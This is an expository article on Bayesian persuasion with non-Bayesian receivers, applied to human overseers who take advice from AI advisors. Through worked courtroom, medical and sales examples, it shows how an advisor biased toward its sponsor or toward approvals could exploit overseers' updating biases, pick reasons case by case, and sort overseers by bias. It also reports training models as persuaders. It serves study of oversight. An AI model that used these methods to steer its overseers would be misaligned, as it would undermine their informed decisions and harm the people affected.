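# Persuading receivers who do not reason like Bayesians: theory and evidence on biased human overseers and AI advisors

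## What Bayesian persuasion is and what it promises a rational receiver

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can steer the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information is produced and shown to her. The receiver sees the information and takes an action that matters to both of them. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or make the decision himself. The receiver is "Bayesian" in that she knows how the evidence came about and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) set out the model in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Kamenica's (2019) review, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists applications to school grades, bank stress tests, medical testing and the placing of speed traps.

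An AI system that only gives advice fits the same description. Suppose a hospital uses a medical model to recommend treatments, and a doctor decides on each prescription. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine such a model preferring good treatments, other things equal, but also favouring its sponsor's drugs. The model can benefit the sponsor only through what it tells the doctor, who is its overseer, the person who receives the advice and keeps the formal right to decide. If the overseer reasons perfectly, there is an exact limit on how much the advisor can gain. Human overseers do not reason perfectly, and this limit is the benchmark for judging how much more an advisor could gain from them.

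### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the model with a prosecutor, who is the sender, and a judge, who is the receiver. The unknown fact, called the state, is whether the defendant is guilty. Both start with the same prior, the probability of guilt before any evidence. This example uses 0.25, while Kamenica and Gentzkow use 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

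The prosecutor first chooses a signal, a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state. In a courtroom, the signal is the design of the investigation, including which forensic tests to run, whom to subpoena and what to ask the expert witness. The judge sees which investigation he chose. Chance then determines whether the defendant is guilty and, with the probabilities the signal sets for that state, which message the judge receives. She reads the message, works out her posterior (the probability of guilt given what she has read) and rules. The prosecutor cannot change the rule or hide the result after the facts come in. This is the commitment assumption, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

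With no investigation the judge stays at 0.25 and acquits everyone. A perfect investigation convicts the guilty quarter. The prosecutor can do better than both with an investigation that yields one of two reports, "incriminating" or "clear". Every guilty defendant gets the incriminating report, and so does one innocent defendant in three. The judge knows all this. On reading an incriminating report she computes

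(1 × 0.25) / (1 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. A clear report goes only to innocent people, so it takes her belief to 0. Half of all defendants get the incriminating report, and she convicts half of all defendants while knowing that three quarters are innocent and that the prosecutor built the investigation to maximise convictions.

This works even on a well-informed judge because evidence that sometimes strengthens her belief in guilt must at other times weaken it. Weakening it does not hurt the prosecutor, since she would have acquitted anyway, while strengthening it enough wins him a conviction. He therefore chooses evidence that leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. If she were any more confident when convicting, he could have used the evidence to convict another innocent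 defendant.

To show that no investigation beats this one, Kamenica and Gentzkow search over posteriors instead of signals. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors that a signal produces to average to the prior when weighted by how often they occur. This condition is called Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the prior. The paper's key proposition is that this is the only restriction on the sender, so for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. In that signal, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior probability of that state after the message, times how often the message occurs, divided by the prior probability of the state. An innocent defendant therefore gets the incriminating report with probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75, or one third.

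The best posteriors can be read off a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. If a signal leads to two possible beliefs, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The most he can get is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve lying on or above his payoff curve. Finding that curve is called concavification. In the example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and stays flat afterwards, so its height at the prior of 0.25 is 0.5. The best posteriors are the ends of the sloping part, 0 and 0.5. Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler devised the technique in the 1960s while working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American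 negotiating tactics might reveal information about the American arsenal.

The graph also shows that persuasion is pointless when the sender's payoff curve is concave, because he does best to reveal nothing. When the curve is convex, he does best to reveal everything.

### What the judge gets out of it

As long as every guilty defendant is convicted, the judge's only mistakes are convictions of innocent people. If she convicts a share r of all defendants, those mistakes make up r − 0.25 of the cases, so her accuracy is 1 − (r − 0.25), or 1.25 − r. At the prosecutor's optimum, r is 0.5 and her accuracy is 0.75, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The investigation is informative, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit from it.

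The table varies a single number, the share of innocent defendants who receive the incriminating report. Every guilty defendant receives it throughout.

| Innocent defendants with an incriminating report | Judge's belief after that report | Share she convicts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One in six | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| One in three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One in two | 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 |
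| All | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

If more than one in three innocent defendants receive the report, a Bayesian judge stops convicting on it, and the prosecutor loses every conviction. A judge who still convicted on the report when half of the innocent received it would convict 62.5 percent of defendants, and her accuracy would fall to 0.625, lower than if she ignored the prosecutor. A Bayesian judge never does worse than she would by ignoring the prosecutor.

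The model gives a receiver who fits it two guarantees. The first is a cap on the sender's gain. The judge convicts only when his belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and his beliefs must average 0.25, so he can convict in at most half of all cases, however the investigation is designed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the cap also holds beyond their set-up, because the sender gains at least as much under full commitment as in any other communication game with the same payoffs and prior, including games in which he can lie freely or stay silent.

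The other guarantee is that listening never leaves her worse off on average. After each message she could still take the action she would have taken with no information, and she does something else only if she expects to do at least as well. Because her posteriors average to her prior, those expectations are right on average. The guarantee covers only her own payoff, not the harm to innocent defendants she convicts. It holds only on average, and she will often be wrong in particular cases. It also allows her to gain nothing, as in the example.

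Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, contrary to the second guarantee, limited rationality may be the cause. It may also help explain slanted research. In their example, a lobbyist who funds studies to sway a well-meaning politician does best to pay for either a fully revealing study or none, yet industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer three possible explanations: the intended audience is not fully rational, the lobbyists cannot bind themselves not to distort the results, or the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

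### Whether a deployed AI model is committed

Without commitment, the prosecutor could write whatever report he liked after learning the facts. He would call everyone guilty, the judge would expect this, and his reports would not change her beliefs. The law supplies some commitment in American courts, where *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the accused. An AI advisor would also need some source of commitment.

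A school may know each student's ability perfectly before it awards a grade, which seems to break the model's assumption that the sender chooses a signal before learning the state. Kamenica argues that this does not matter because the signal is the grading policy, which is public, and because there are many students and everyone knows how ability is spread among them. A deployed language model looks similar, since one set of weights answers a great many users. Collina and colleagues make this reading explicit by having each AI provider commit to a rule for continuing any conversation, much as it does when it releases a version with fixed weights.

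Collina and colleagues also assume that the user knows those rules, and here the comparison with the school weakens. An advisor with fixed weights follows a stable rule, but an overseer usually has to infer from experience how often it recommends something when it shouldn't. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that signals designed for a receiver who knows the rule work less well when she has to learn it over repeated rounds. The running example suggests one reason. The best signal leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so if she even slightly overestimates how many innocent people get incriminating reports, she acquits everyone.

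Providers also revise their rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* publicly states how the company wants its Claude models to behave, but Anthropic warns that their behaviour might not always match the document and expects to change it in important ways. The document is useful to an overseer but falls well short of commitment. A platform may also bind itself only part of the time. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) models a recommender that follows a fixed policy in some cases and uses its discretion in others, while the user cannot tell which case she is in. Its remedy is for a trusted certifier to publish evidence about the system before deployment, and the paper assumes that the platform cannot manipulate that evidence.

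Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, reject the commitment reading. They argue that language models speak after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to an externally verified policy, so the right model is cheap talk, in which a sender who already knows the state sends costless messages that the receiver cannot check. Their point about verification is harder to answer than their point about timing, since the school in Kamenica's example also sees the student first.

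Their experiment complicates both readings. They gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and rewarded them for getting a receiver to settle on that number plus a fixed bias. Cheap-talk theory predicts messages that name only a range, but the models mostly reported the true number plus the bias. A receiver who knows to subtract the bias can recover the true number, while one who takes the report at face value settles on exactly the figure the sender wanted.

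How much commitment the advisor needs depends on what it wants. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a receiver who sees only how often each message occurs, not how the sender produces it. The sender can then tamper with individual cases as long as the totals stay the same. A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state, like the prosecutor, gains nothing by tampering, because swapping a guilty defendant's report with an innocent one's leaves the number of convictions unchanged. An advisor that wants approvals whatever the merits is in the same position, and an overseer who knows its approval rate has most of what the model requires.

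In Lin and Liu's used-car example, by contrast, three cars in ten are good, and the buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the seller would pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, and sell 60 percent of his stock. But he values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one. If the buyer can see only that 60 percent pass, the seller profits by failing the good cars and passing bad ones in their place. The buyer anticipates this, so nothing the seller says can be both useful and credible. An AI advisor is in the same position if it gains most from approval of the proposals its overseer should refuse, and a rational overseer who can see only how often it recommends approval should ignore its recommendations.

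Other ways to do without commitment depend on the receiver's sophistication. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs a number of experiments unknown to the receiver and discloses one verifiable result. The posteriors from the original model can still arise because the receiver allows for the sender picking the result that suits him. This argument does not apply to an overseer who fails to make that allowance.

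Full commitment is the advisor's best case, so doubts about commitment can only reduce what it gets from a rational overseer. This cap depends on the overseer correctly understanding the advisor's reporting rule. If the judge believes that only guilty defendants receive incriminating reports, when in fact all defendants do, she convicts everyone and her accuracy is 0.25.

### Where people depart from the model

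In the first circulated version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) acknowledged earlier work on persuading people who are not perfect Bayesians, and argued that judging the evidence on such failures required understanding the rational case first. One failure is misreading a single message, so that a person's belief moves too far or not far enough. Theorists describe this with a distortion function, which turns the correct posterior into the one she actually holds. Even someone who reads each message correctly can combine them wrongly, for instance by treating two reports from one source as independent (correlation neglect). She may also accept the sender's own account of what the evidence means. Experience may not correct these errors, because she may be learning with a model of the world that excludes the true process. Overseers who consult one another may adopt an opinion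 that was itself based on theirs.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much these failures matter. A theorem shows exactly how well a sender can do against a receiver with a given bias, but not whether anyone has that bias. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the prior and the signal, so she knows the correct posterior and can measure how far a participant's belief strays from it, though usually with abstract tasks and small payments. Trials that randomly assign people to AI advice show how much the advice changes their decisions. The AI in these trials rarely exploits people as effectively as it could, so a small effect is weak evidence that larger effects aren't possible. Records of deployed systems cover real stakes and many users, but they seldom include the decision the same person would have made alone, and often nobody knows what the right decision was.

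## Models of a receiver who misreads one message

The cap of one half on the prosecutor's conviction rate assumes that the judge works out the probability of guilt correctly from each report. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in the working paper *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the model. The judge still knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and acts on her belief, but the belief may be wrong. The prosecutor reasons correctly, which de Clippel and Zhang think natural for someone who takes the trouble to design evidence, and he knows what kind of mistake the judge makes. The abstract of the final article, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022, gives the same central result as the working paper and adds the question of when persuasion harms the receiver.

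### Building the mistake into the payoff curve

Suppose that after some report the correct probability of guilt is ν. A judge who makes a systematic mistake instead holds the belief D(ν), where D is her distortion function. D may depend on the prior, but it must give the same belief for the same ν whichever investigation produced the report. A Bayesian judge has D(ν) = ν.

The prosecutor can still search over posteriors because the correct posteriors still average to the prior. They describe the defendants, and the judge's opinion of the reports doesn't change how many of the people behind each report are guilty. Once he knows D, the correct posterior also tells him what she will believe and therefore what she will do. So he can plot his payoff against the correct posterior with her mistake already included. Write v̂(ν, ν′) for the sender's expected payoff when the correct belief is ν and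 the receiver acts on the belief ν′. The modified payoff curve is

v̌(ν) = v̂(ν, D(ν)),

and its concavification at the prior gives the most he can get. In the courtroom the modified curve is still a step from 0 to 1. The step now comes at the lowest correct probability of guilt at which she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. If that probability is t, and t is above the prior, he gets a share 0.25/t of defendants convicted.

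### Reacting too little or too much

Several rules that psychologists and economists had already proposed fit this frame. Under conservative updating, which Ward Edwards described in 1968, the receiver stops part of the way between the prior and the correct posterior:

D(ν) = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × ν.

With χ = 0 she is Bayesian, and with χ = 1 she never changes her mind.

The rule that economists use most comes from David Grether's work of 1980. It puts an exponent on each ingredient of Bayes' rule, so that the receiver's belief in a state is proportional to

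(prior probability of the state)^α × (likelihood of the message in that state)^β.

Dividing by the sum over all states makes her beliefs add up to one. Bayes' rule is the case α = β = 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 gives the prior too much weight. A β below 1 is underinference, and a β above 1 is overinference. The distortion function is proportional to ν^β × prior^(α − β), because the likelihood of a message is proportional to the correct posterior ν divided by the prior.

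Odds are easier to work with when there are only two states. The judge's odds of guilt are the prior odds raised to the power α, times the likelihood ratio raised to the power β. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent.

Take a judge with α = 1 and β = 2, who reacts to each report as though she had received two independent copies of it. The prosecutor again gives every guilty defendant the incriminating report, along with a share x of the innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1/x. The prior odds are 0.25 to 0.75, or 1/3, and her odds after the report are

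(1/3) × (1/x)².

She convicts when these odds are at least 1, which requires x² to be at most 1/3 and x to be at most 0.577. The prosecutor goes to that limit. She then convicts the guilty quarter and 57.7 percent of the innocent, which comes to

0.25 + 0.577 × 0.75 = 0.683

of all defendants, and her accuracy is 1.25 − 0.683 = 0.567. Concavification gives the same figure. Of the people she convicts, 0.25/0.683, or 36.6 percent, are guilty, so the modified payoff curve steps up at 0.366. The straight line from the origin to the top of that step has a height of 0.25/0.366 = 0.683 at the prior.

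The same calculation for the other biases gives the following results.

| Judge | Innocent defendants with an incriminating report | Correct probability of guilt when she convicts | Share she convicts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Underinference, β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Overinference, β = 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
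| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Both guarantees that hold for a Bayesian receiver fail in the last two rows. The prosecutor gets more than half of all defendants convicted, and the judge scores below the 0.75 she would get by ignoring every report. When the overinferring judge convicts, she thinks she has an even chance of being right, but she is right only 37 percent of the time. She holds a belief of 0.5 in 68 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, so her average belief is 0.34, above the prior of 0.25, and the investigation makes her more suspicious of defendants overall. The investigation that is best against a Bayesian judge would have raised her belief to 0.75 after an incriminating report. Since she convicts at 0.5, the prosecutor can have the investigation incriminate more innocent people and still get them convicted.

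Judges who react too little to a message are harder to persuade and therefore more accurate, but in other settings a bias in the same direction can leave the person who has it worse off.

Under Grether's rule the share of innocent defendants who can get the incriminating report is 3^(−α/β), so only the ratio of α to β matters. A judge with α = β = 0.5 underweights the prior and the evidence equally. These two mistakes cancel exactly when her cutoff is even odds, as it is here, and she convicts half of all defendants, as a Bayesian would. A judge with β = 0.5 and α = 0.3 also reacts too little to evidence, but she neglects the prior even more and convicts 64 percent. An overseer who reacts too little to evidence is therefore not necessarily safe from exploitation. The values in the table are only illustrations, and the size of α and β in real people has to be measured in the laboratory.

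The conservative and underinferring judges happen to share a row of results with these numbers, but they respond differently to proof of guilt. Proof makes the underinferring judge certain, since the likelihood ratio is infinite. It raises the conservative judge's belief in guilt only to 0.625 when χ = 0.5. If χ is above two thirds, her belief stays below 0.5 even after proof, so she acquits everyone whatever the prosecutor does.

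Base-rate neglect is peculiar in that even a message with no information moves the receiver. A judge with α = 0.5 who starts with a 0.25 belief in guilt moves to 0.37 after reading a report that every defendant receives. If she convicted at 0.35 instead of 0.5, she would acquit everyone without a report and convict everyone after an empty one. De Clippel and Zhang therefore measure the sender's gain relative to sending no message, rather than an empty one. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows that a prosecutor who can send reports one after another gains further from this effect.

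### Wrong priors, motivated beliefs and weighted probabilities

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a receiver who applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from a different prior than the sender. She too has a distortion function, because the strength of the evidence can be worked out from the correct posterior, and that strength and her own prior determine her belief. Suppose the judge thinks that 40 percent of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 25 percent. Her prior odds of guilt are 2/3, so the prosecutor can give the incriminating report to two thirds of the innocent and she will still convict. She convicts three quarters of all defendants, and half of her verdicts are correct. This is worse than any result in the table, though many people would think her error small. The receiver in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov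 and Kerman, 2025) has a subtler error in his prior, because he knows how common each of two features of the world is but ignores the connection between them.

A receiver with motivated beliefs dislikes holding a belief far from the one she prefers, but she also dislikes straying from the correct one. She settles on the belief that minimises her total discomfort. If both discomforts grow with the square of the distance and have equal weight, that belief is halfway between the two. When the belief she prefers is her prior, this makes her the conservative judge with χ = 0.5. If she instead prefers to believe the defendant is guilty, and moves one fifth of the way from the correct posterior towards certainty of guilt, she convicts once the correct probability of guilt reaches 0.375, and the prosecutor gets two thirds of defendants convicted.

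Probability weighting affects how people use a belief, not how they form it. People choosing under risk tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The weighting function serves as D. A judge who treats a 60 percent chance of guilt as 50 percent convicts only when the chance is at least 60 percent, and the prosecutor's share falls to 0.42.

In the courtroom, each of these biases works like a change in the standard of proof. The prosecutor treats the conservative judge as he would treat a Bayesian judge who demanded a belief of 0.75. De Clippel and Zhang prove a general version for distortion functions of the conservative type, in which the receiver moves a fixed fraction of the way towards some reference belief. The sender's best signal is then the one he would choose for a Bayesian receiver with suitably altered payoffs. The biased receiver's actual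 payoffs have not changed, and measured by those she may be better or worse off.

### A sender who is unsure of the bias

A sender who knows only how common each bias is can still use concavification, by averaging the modified payoff curves. Suppose a prosecutor faces either the Bayesian judge or the one with β = 2 and can't tell which. He can run the standard investigation, which convinces both judges and convicts half of all defendants. Or he can design the investigation for the overinferring judge, which convicts 68 percent if he faces her and nobody otherwise. The second option convicts more defendants on average only if he faces her at least 73 percent of the time. When the two judges are equally common, he therefore chooses the standard investigation, and the biased judge is no worse off than a Bayesian. If he could tell them apart, he would convict 59 percent on average. An advisor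 that serves many overseers therefore gains from telling them apart, which a prosecutor can seldom do.

A more cautious sender might fear that any receiver's belief could be off by a small amount. De Clippel and Zhang model this sender as planning for the worst case within that margin. With a margin of 0.05, the prosecutor aims for a correct posterior of 0.55, and his conviction rate falls from 50 to 45 percent.

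Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same formulas to build training opponents for language models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They built courtroom persuasion games from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and instructed models playing the court to update by Bayes' rule, by Grether's rule or by a conservative or motivated rule. Large models could roughly follow the formulas from a prompt, but small ones could not. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' errors by 26.5 percent at parameter values outside the training set. Small models trained as persuaders against a mixture of decision-makers then moved beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent further on average than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when persuading GPT-5-mini. The gain is modest, and it is weak evidence about people because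 the receivers were simulations. But it came from varying the receivers' updating rules in training, which is easy for a developer to do.

### When a distortion function exists

Concavification requires the receiver to have a distortion function. De Clippel and Zhang show that she has one if and only if she forms the same belief after any two messages whose likelihoods stand in the same proportion across the states, even if the messages come from different investigations. Suppose one report goes to every guilty defendant and a third of the innocent, and another goes to 30 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent. Both favour guilt by three to one, so a judge with a distortion function must hold the same belief after either. Her belief can't depend on the report's name or on the other reports she might have received.

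The test works because, for a given prior, each correct posterior corresponds to one set of likelihood ratios, so a belief that depends only on the ratios depends only on the correct posterior. Grether's rule passes the test because multiplying all the likelihoods by a common factor multiplies every term in the formula by the same power of that factor, which then cancels.

Some plausible receivers form beliefs that do not depend only on the correct posterior. One stops paying attention when an investigation has too many possible results, so her reaction to a report depends on which other reports were possible. Another, from Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's 1999 model of confirmation bias, sometimes mistakes a message against her view for one in its favour, so the same correct posterior can leave her with either of two beliefs.

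A more familiar kind of receiver reads a long report section by section, draws the correct conclusion from each section taken alone, and averages the conclusions. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, two states, A and B, are equally likely, and a report has two sections, each either positive or negative. The following probabilities reproduce their result for any γ between 1/4 and 1/2.

| Sections that come out positive | Probability in state A | Probability in state B |
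|---|---|---|
| Both | γ | γ |
| Exactly one | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/2 − γ | 1 − γ |

Two positive sections are equally likely in either state, so a Bayesian who sees them stays at 1/2 whatever γ is. Each section is positive with probability γ + 1/4 in state A (where the two sections are equally likely to be the single positive one) and γ in state B, so a positive section taken alone favours A. The averaging receiver's belief in A is (1 + 4γ)/(1 + 8γ), which is 0.67 when γ is 1/4 and 0.6 when γ is 1/2. The correct posterior is 1/2 in both cases, so the averaging receiver's belief is not a function of it. The same example shows that the belief of a receiver who neglects correlation is not a function of the correct posterior either.

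The averaging receiver's beliefs still average to the prior, and de Clippel and Zhang note that a sender who cares only about her action gains no more from her than from a Bayesian. But unlike a Bayesian, she can be worse off with a report than without one. Suppose γ is 1/4 and she should act only if A has a probability of at least 0.6. With no report she does nothing. After two positive sections she believes 0.67 and acts, although the odds are even. After one positive and one negative section, which happens only in state A, the average of her two conclusions is 0.53 and she doesn't act.

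### Recommendations and the reasons for them

A sender persuading a Bayesian receiver never needs to do more than recommend an action, which is a form of the revelation principle. If the receiver would approve after either of two messages, the sender can replace both with the single message "approve". Her posterior after that message is a weighted average of the two earlier posteriors, so she still approves. If her beliefs are distorted, she may not approve after the combined message.

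The revelation principle can't fail in the courtroom example because there are only two states, so a belief is a single number. Any distortion that rises with the correct posterior then keeps the belief after the merged message between the beliefs after the two messages it replaces. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and a distortion can bend the straight line between two points. De Clippel and Zhang show that, with three or more states, a one-to-one distortion function preserves the revelation principle only if it maps straight lines to straight lines. Conservative updating, a wrong prior, and base-rate neglect on its own all do this, but Grether's rule with any β other than 1 does not.

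Their own counterexample uses three equally likely states and a receiver with β = 2. A medical case with the same structure shows what the sender gains. A patient has disease X, Y or Z with equal probability. A drug helps patients with X or Y and harms patients with Z, and the doctor prescribes it if she puts the probability of Z at 0.2 or less. Without advice, she puts that probability at one third and doesn't prescribe. The advisor wants the drug prescribed as often as possible.

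Suppose the advisor reports "probably X" for every patient with X and "probably Y" for every patient with Y, and splits the patients with Z evenly between the two reports. The likelihood of "probably X" is then 1 for X, 0 for Y and 0.5 for Z. The doctor with β = 2 squares these likelihoods, puts the probability of Z at 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and prescribes. "Probably Y" works the same way, so every patient gets the drug. If the advisor merges the two reports into "prescribe", every patient receives the same message, so the doctor learns nothing, keeps the probability of Z at one third and refuses. With bare recommendations, the advisor can get the drug to at most 90 percent of patients, which includes everyone with X or Y and 71 percent of those with Z. With a Bayesian doctor, the maximum is 83 percent, with or without reasons.

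A doctor with β = 0.5 responds the other way. Specific reports weaken the case for the drug to her, so the advisor can reach only 71 percent of patients with them, compared with 75 percent with a bare recommendation. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, found a similar divide under a more general rule than Grether's, in which separate, arbitrary functions distort the prior and the likelihoods. The curvature of the likelihood distortion changes which states the sender's best signal reveals completely, while the distortion of the prior does not change that signal qualitatively.

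When an overseer overinfers, modeling an AI advisor as a source of recommendations to approve or refuse leaves out part of its influence, because the advisor could win approvals by choosing which reason to give in each case. The number of messages to consider is still limited. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, whenever a best signal and a distortion function exist, the sender needs no more messages than there are states.

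## Models in which a bias protects the receiver

The conservative judge with χ = 0.5 convicts fewer defendants than a Bayesian judge and gets more verdicts right. These two effects go together in the courtroom because every conviction of an innocent person is a gain for the prosecutor and a mistake by the judge. In general, though, whether a bias hurts the sender does not determine whether it helps the receiver.

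Beyond a certain point, more stubbornness hurts both the judge and the prosecutor. When χ, which measures the judge's stubbornness, is exactly two thirds, only proof will convince her, so the prosecutor reveals everything and she makes no mistakes. If χ is any higher, even proof doesn't convince her. The prosecutor then wins no convictions, and her accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, no better than a Bayesian judge's.

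### When conservatism costs the sender

A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state, like the prosecutor, cares only about how often the receiver ends up with each belief. A conservative receiver's beliefs average to the prior, as a Bayesian's do, but she assigns each state at least χ times its prior probability, however strong the evidence. With χ = 0.5, the judge's belief in guilt stays between 0.125 and 0.625. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, note that a single signal can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets these two conditions.

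Lowering χ makes the receiver less conservative, which widens the range of beliefs the sender can induce without changing their average. The sender can still produce every pattern of beliefs he could before, plus new ones, so he never does worse. De Clippel and Zhang draw this conclusion for every sender with a state-independent payoff. That includes an AI advisor that wants approvals whatever the merits, so an overseer's conservatism can hurt such an advisor but never help it.

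The conclusion fails once the sender also cares about the state. In de Clippel and Zhang's counterexample, a manager decides whether to start a new venture and, if so, whether Abe or Bob will run it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe runs it, the manager gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad, and Abe gets the same payoffs. Bob would make both the gain and the loss larger, and she prefers him once she believes the probability that the venture is good exceeds 0.8. A gain of 2 and a loss of 6 under Bob would produce this threshold. Abe gathers the information for her decision, and he gets nothing if she picks Bob or drops the venture.

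Abe can't simply reveal the truth, because a manager who knew that the venture was good would give it to Bob. With a Bayesian manager he does best to take her belief either to 0 or to exactly 0.8, where she is indifferent and picks him. Her beliefs must average 0.5, so she reaches 0.8 five times in eight, and Abe's expected payoff is

5/8 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 1/4.

Now suppose that the manager is slightly conservative, with χ = 0.1. Evidence that makes the correct probability 5/6 takes her belief only to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.8. Abe can therefore give her more accurate evidence without losing the job to Bob. She reaches 0.8 three times in five, and his expected payoff is

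3/5 × (5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 2) = 3/10.

The manager gains as much as Abe does, since their payoffs are equal whenever she picks him and zero whenever she drops the venture. Both do better still if she is somewhat more conservative. From χ = 0.4 to χ = 2/3, she never becomes confident enough to choose Bob, so Abe reveals everything and each of them gets 1/2. Above χ = 2/3, she won't start the venture even with proof that it is good, and both get nothing.

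### Whether biased people are easier to manipulate

De Clippel and Zhang prove that the Abe example reflects a general result. It covers any two different updating rules whose distortion functions are one-to-one, meaning that different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs. Neither rule is better for the sender in every persuasion problem, even if the states and the prior stay the same. Bayes' rule is one-to-one, so the result applies when comparing a Bayesian with a conservative receiver or with anyone who follows Grether's rule.

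A sender who cares about the state cares about which belief the receiver holds at each correct posterior. A distortion function assigns only one belief to each correct posterior. If two distortion functions differ at some posterior, each produces a combination of correct posterior and belief that the other cannot. Some sender payoffs reward one combination and some reward the other.

People with biases of this kind are therefore neither always easier nor always harder to manipulate than Bayesians, and any claim that they are one or the other has to specify what the sender wants. The theorem doesn't show how common the exceptions are, because its proof uses payoffs chosen to produce them.

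Even when the sender's payoff is state-independent, the bias a sender prefers in a receiver can depend on the belief the sender wants to induce. Suppose one judge is conservative, with χ = 0.5, and a second moves one fifth of the way from the correct posterior towards certainty of guilt. The conservative judge's belief in guilt never exceeds 0.625, while the second judge's can reach 1 but never falls below 0.2. A prosecutor would therefore rather face the second judge, but a defence lawyer who needs a belief of 0.15 or less can get it only from the conservative one.

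The theorem does not cover receivers without a distortion function, and some of them are easier to persuade. A receiver who neglects correlation correctly interprets a report with a single part, so the sender can use such reports to persuade her as he would a Bayesian, and use reports with several parts only when they serve him better. The same is true of a receiver who averages her conclusions from different sections. De Clippel and Zhang show that the sender never does worse with either receiver than with a Bayesian, whatever his payoffs.

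### The buyer who distrusts the product

A bias against the sender improves the receiver's choices in the next example, which de Clippel and Zhang adapt from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A firm wants to sell one unit of a product. The state is what the product would be worth to the buyer, who also has an outside option of known value. She would not buy without further information. The firm decides how much she can learn, for example through a trial version. Her resulting belief is biased and lies a fraction χ of the way from the correct posterior to a fixed opinion of the product.

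De Clippel and Zhang show that the firm does best to reveal only whether the product's value to the buyer is above some threshold. It sets the threshold as low as it can while still leaving her willing to buy when she hears that the value is above it. For example, suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, her outside option is worth 0.6, and her fixed opinion puts the average value at 0.3.

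| χ | Average value the firm must deliver | Bar | How often she buys | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | More than 1 | None | Never | 0.60 |

The Bayesian buyer buys too often. She wants to buy only when the product is worth more than 0.6 to her, but the firm also sells to her when it is worth between 0.2 and 0.6, and her losses there cancel her gains. Distrust makes her harder to convince, so the firm has to raise the lowest value at which it sells to her. With χ = 0.4 she buys exactly when a fully informed buyer would. With more distrust she misses good purchases, and if she is distrustful enough she never buys. The firm's sales fall from each row of the table to the next, even where her payoff also falls.

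A bias in favour of the product does the opposite. If her fixed opinion puts the average value at 0.8 and χ is one third, she always buys after an empty message. Her average payoff is then 0.5, less than she would get by never buying.

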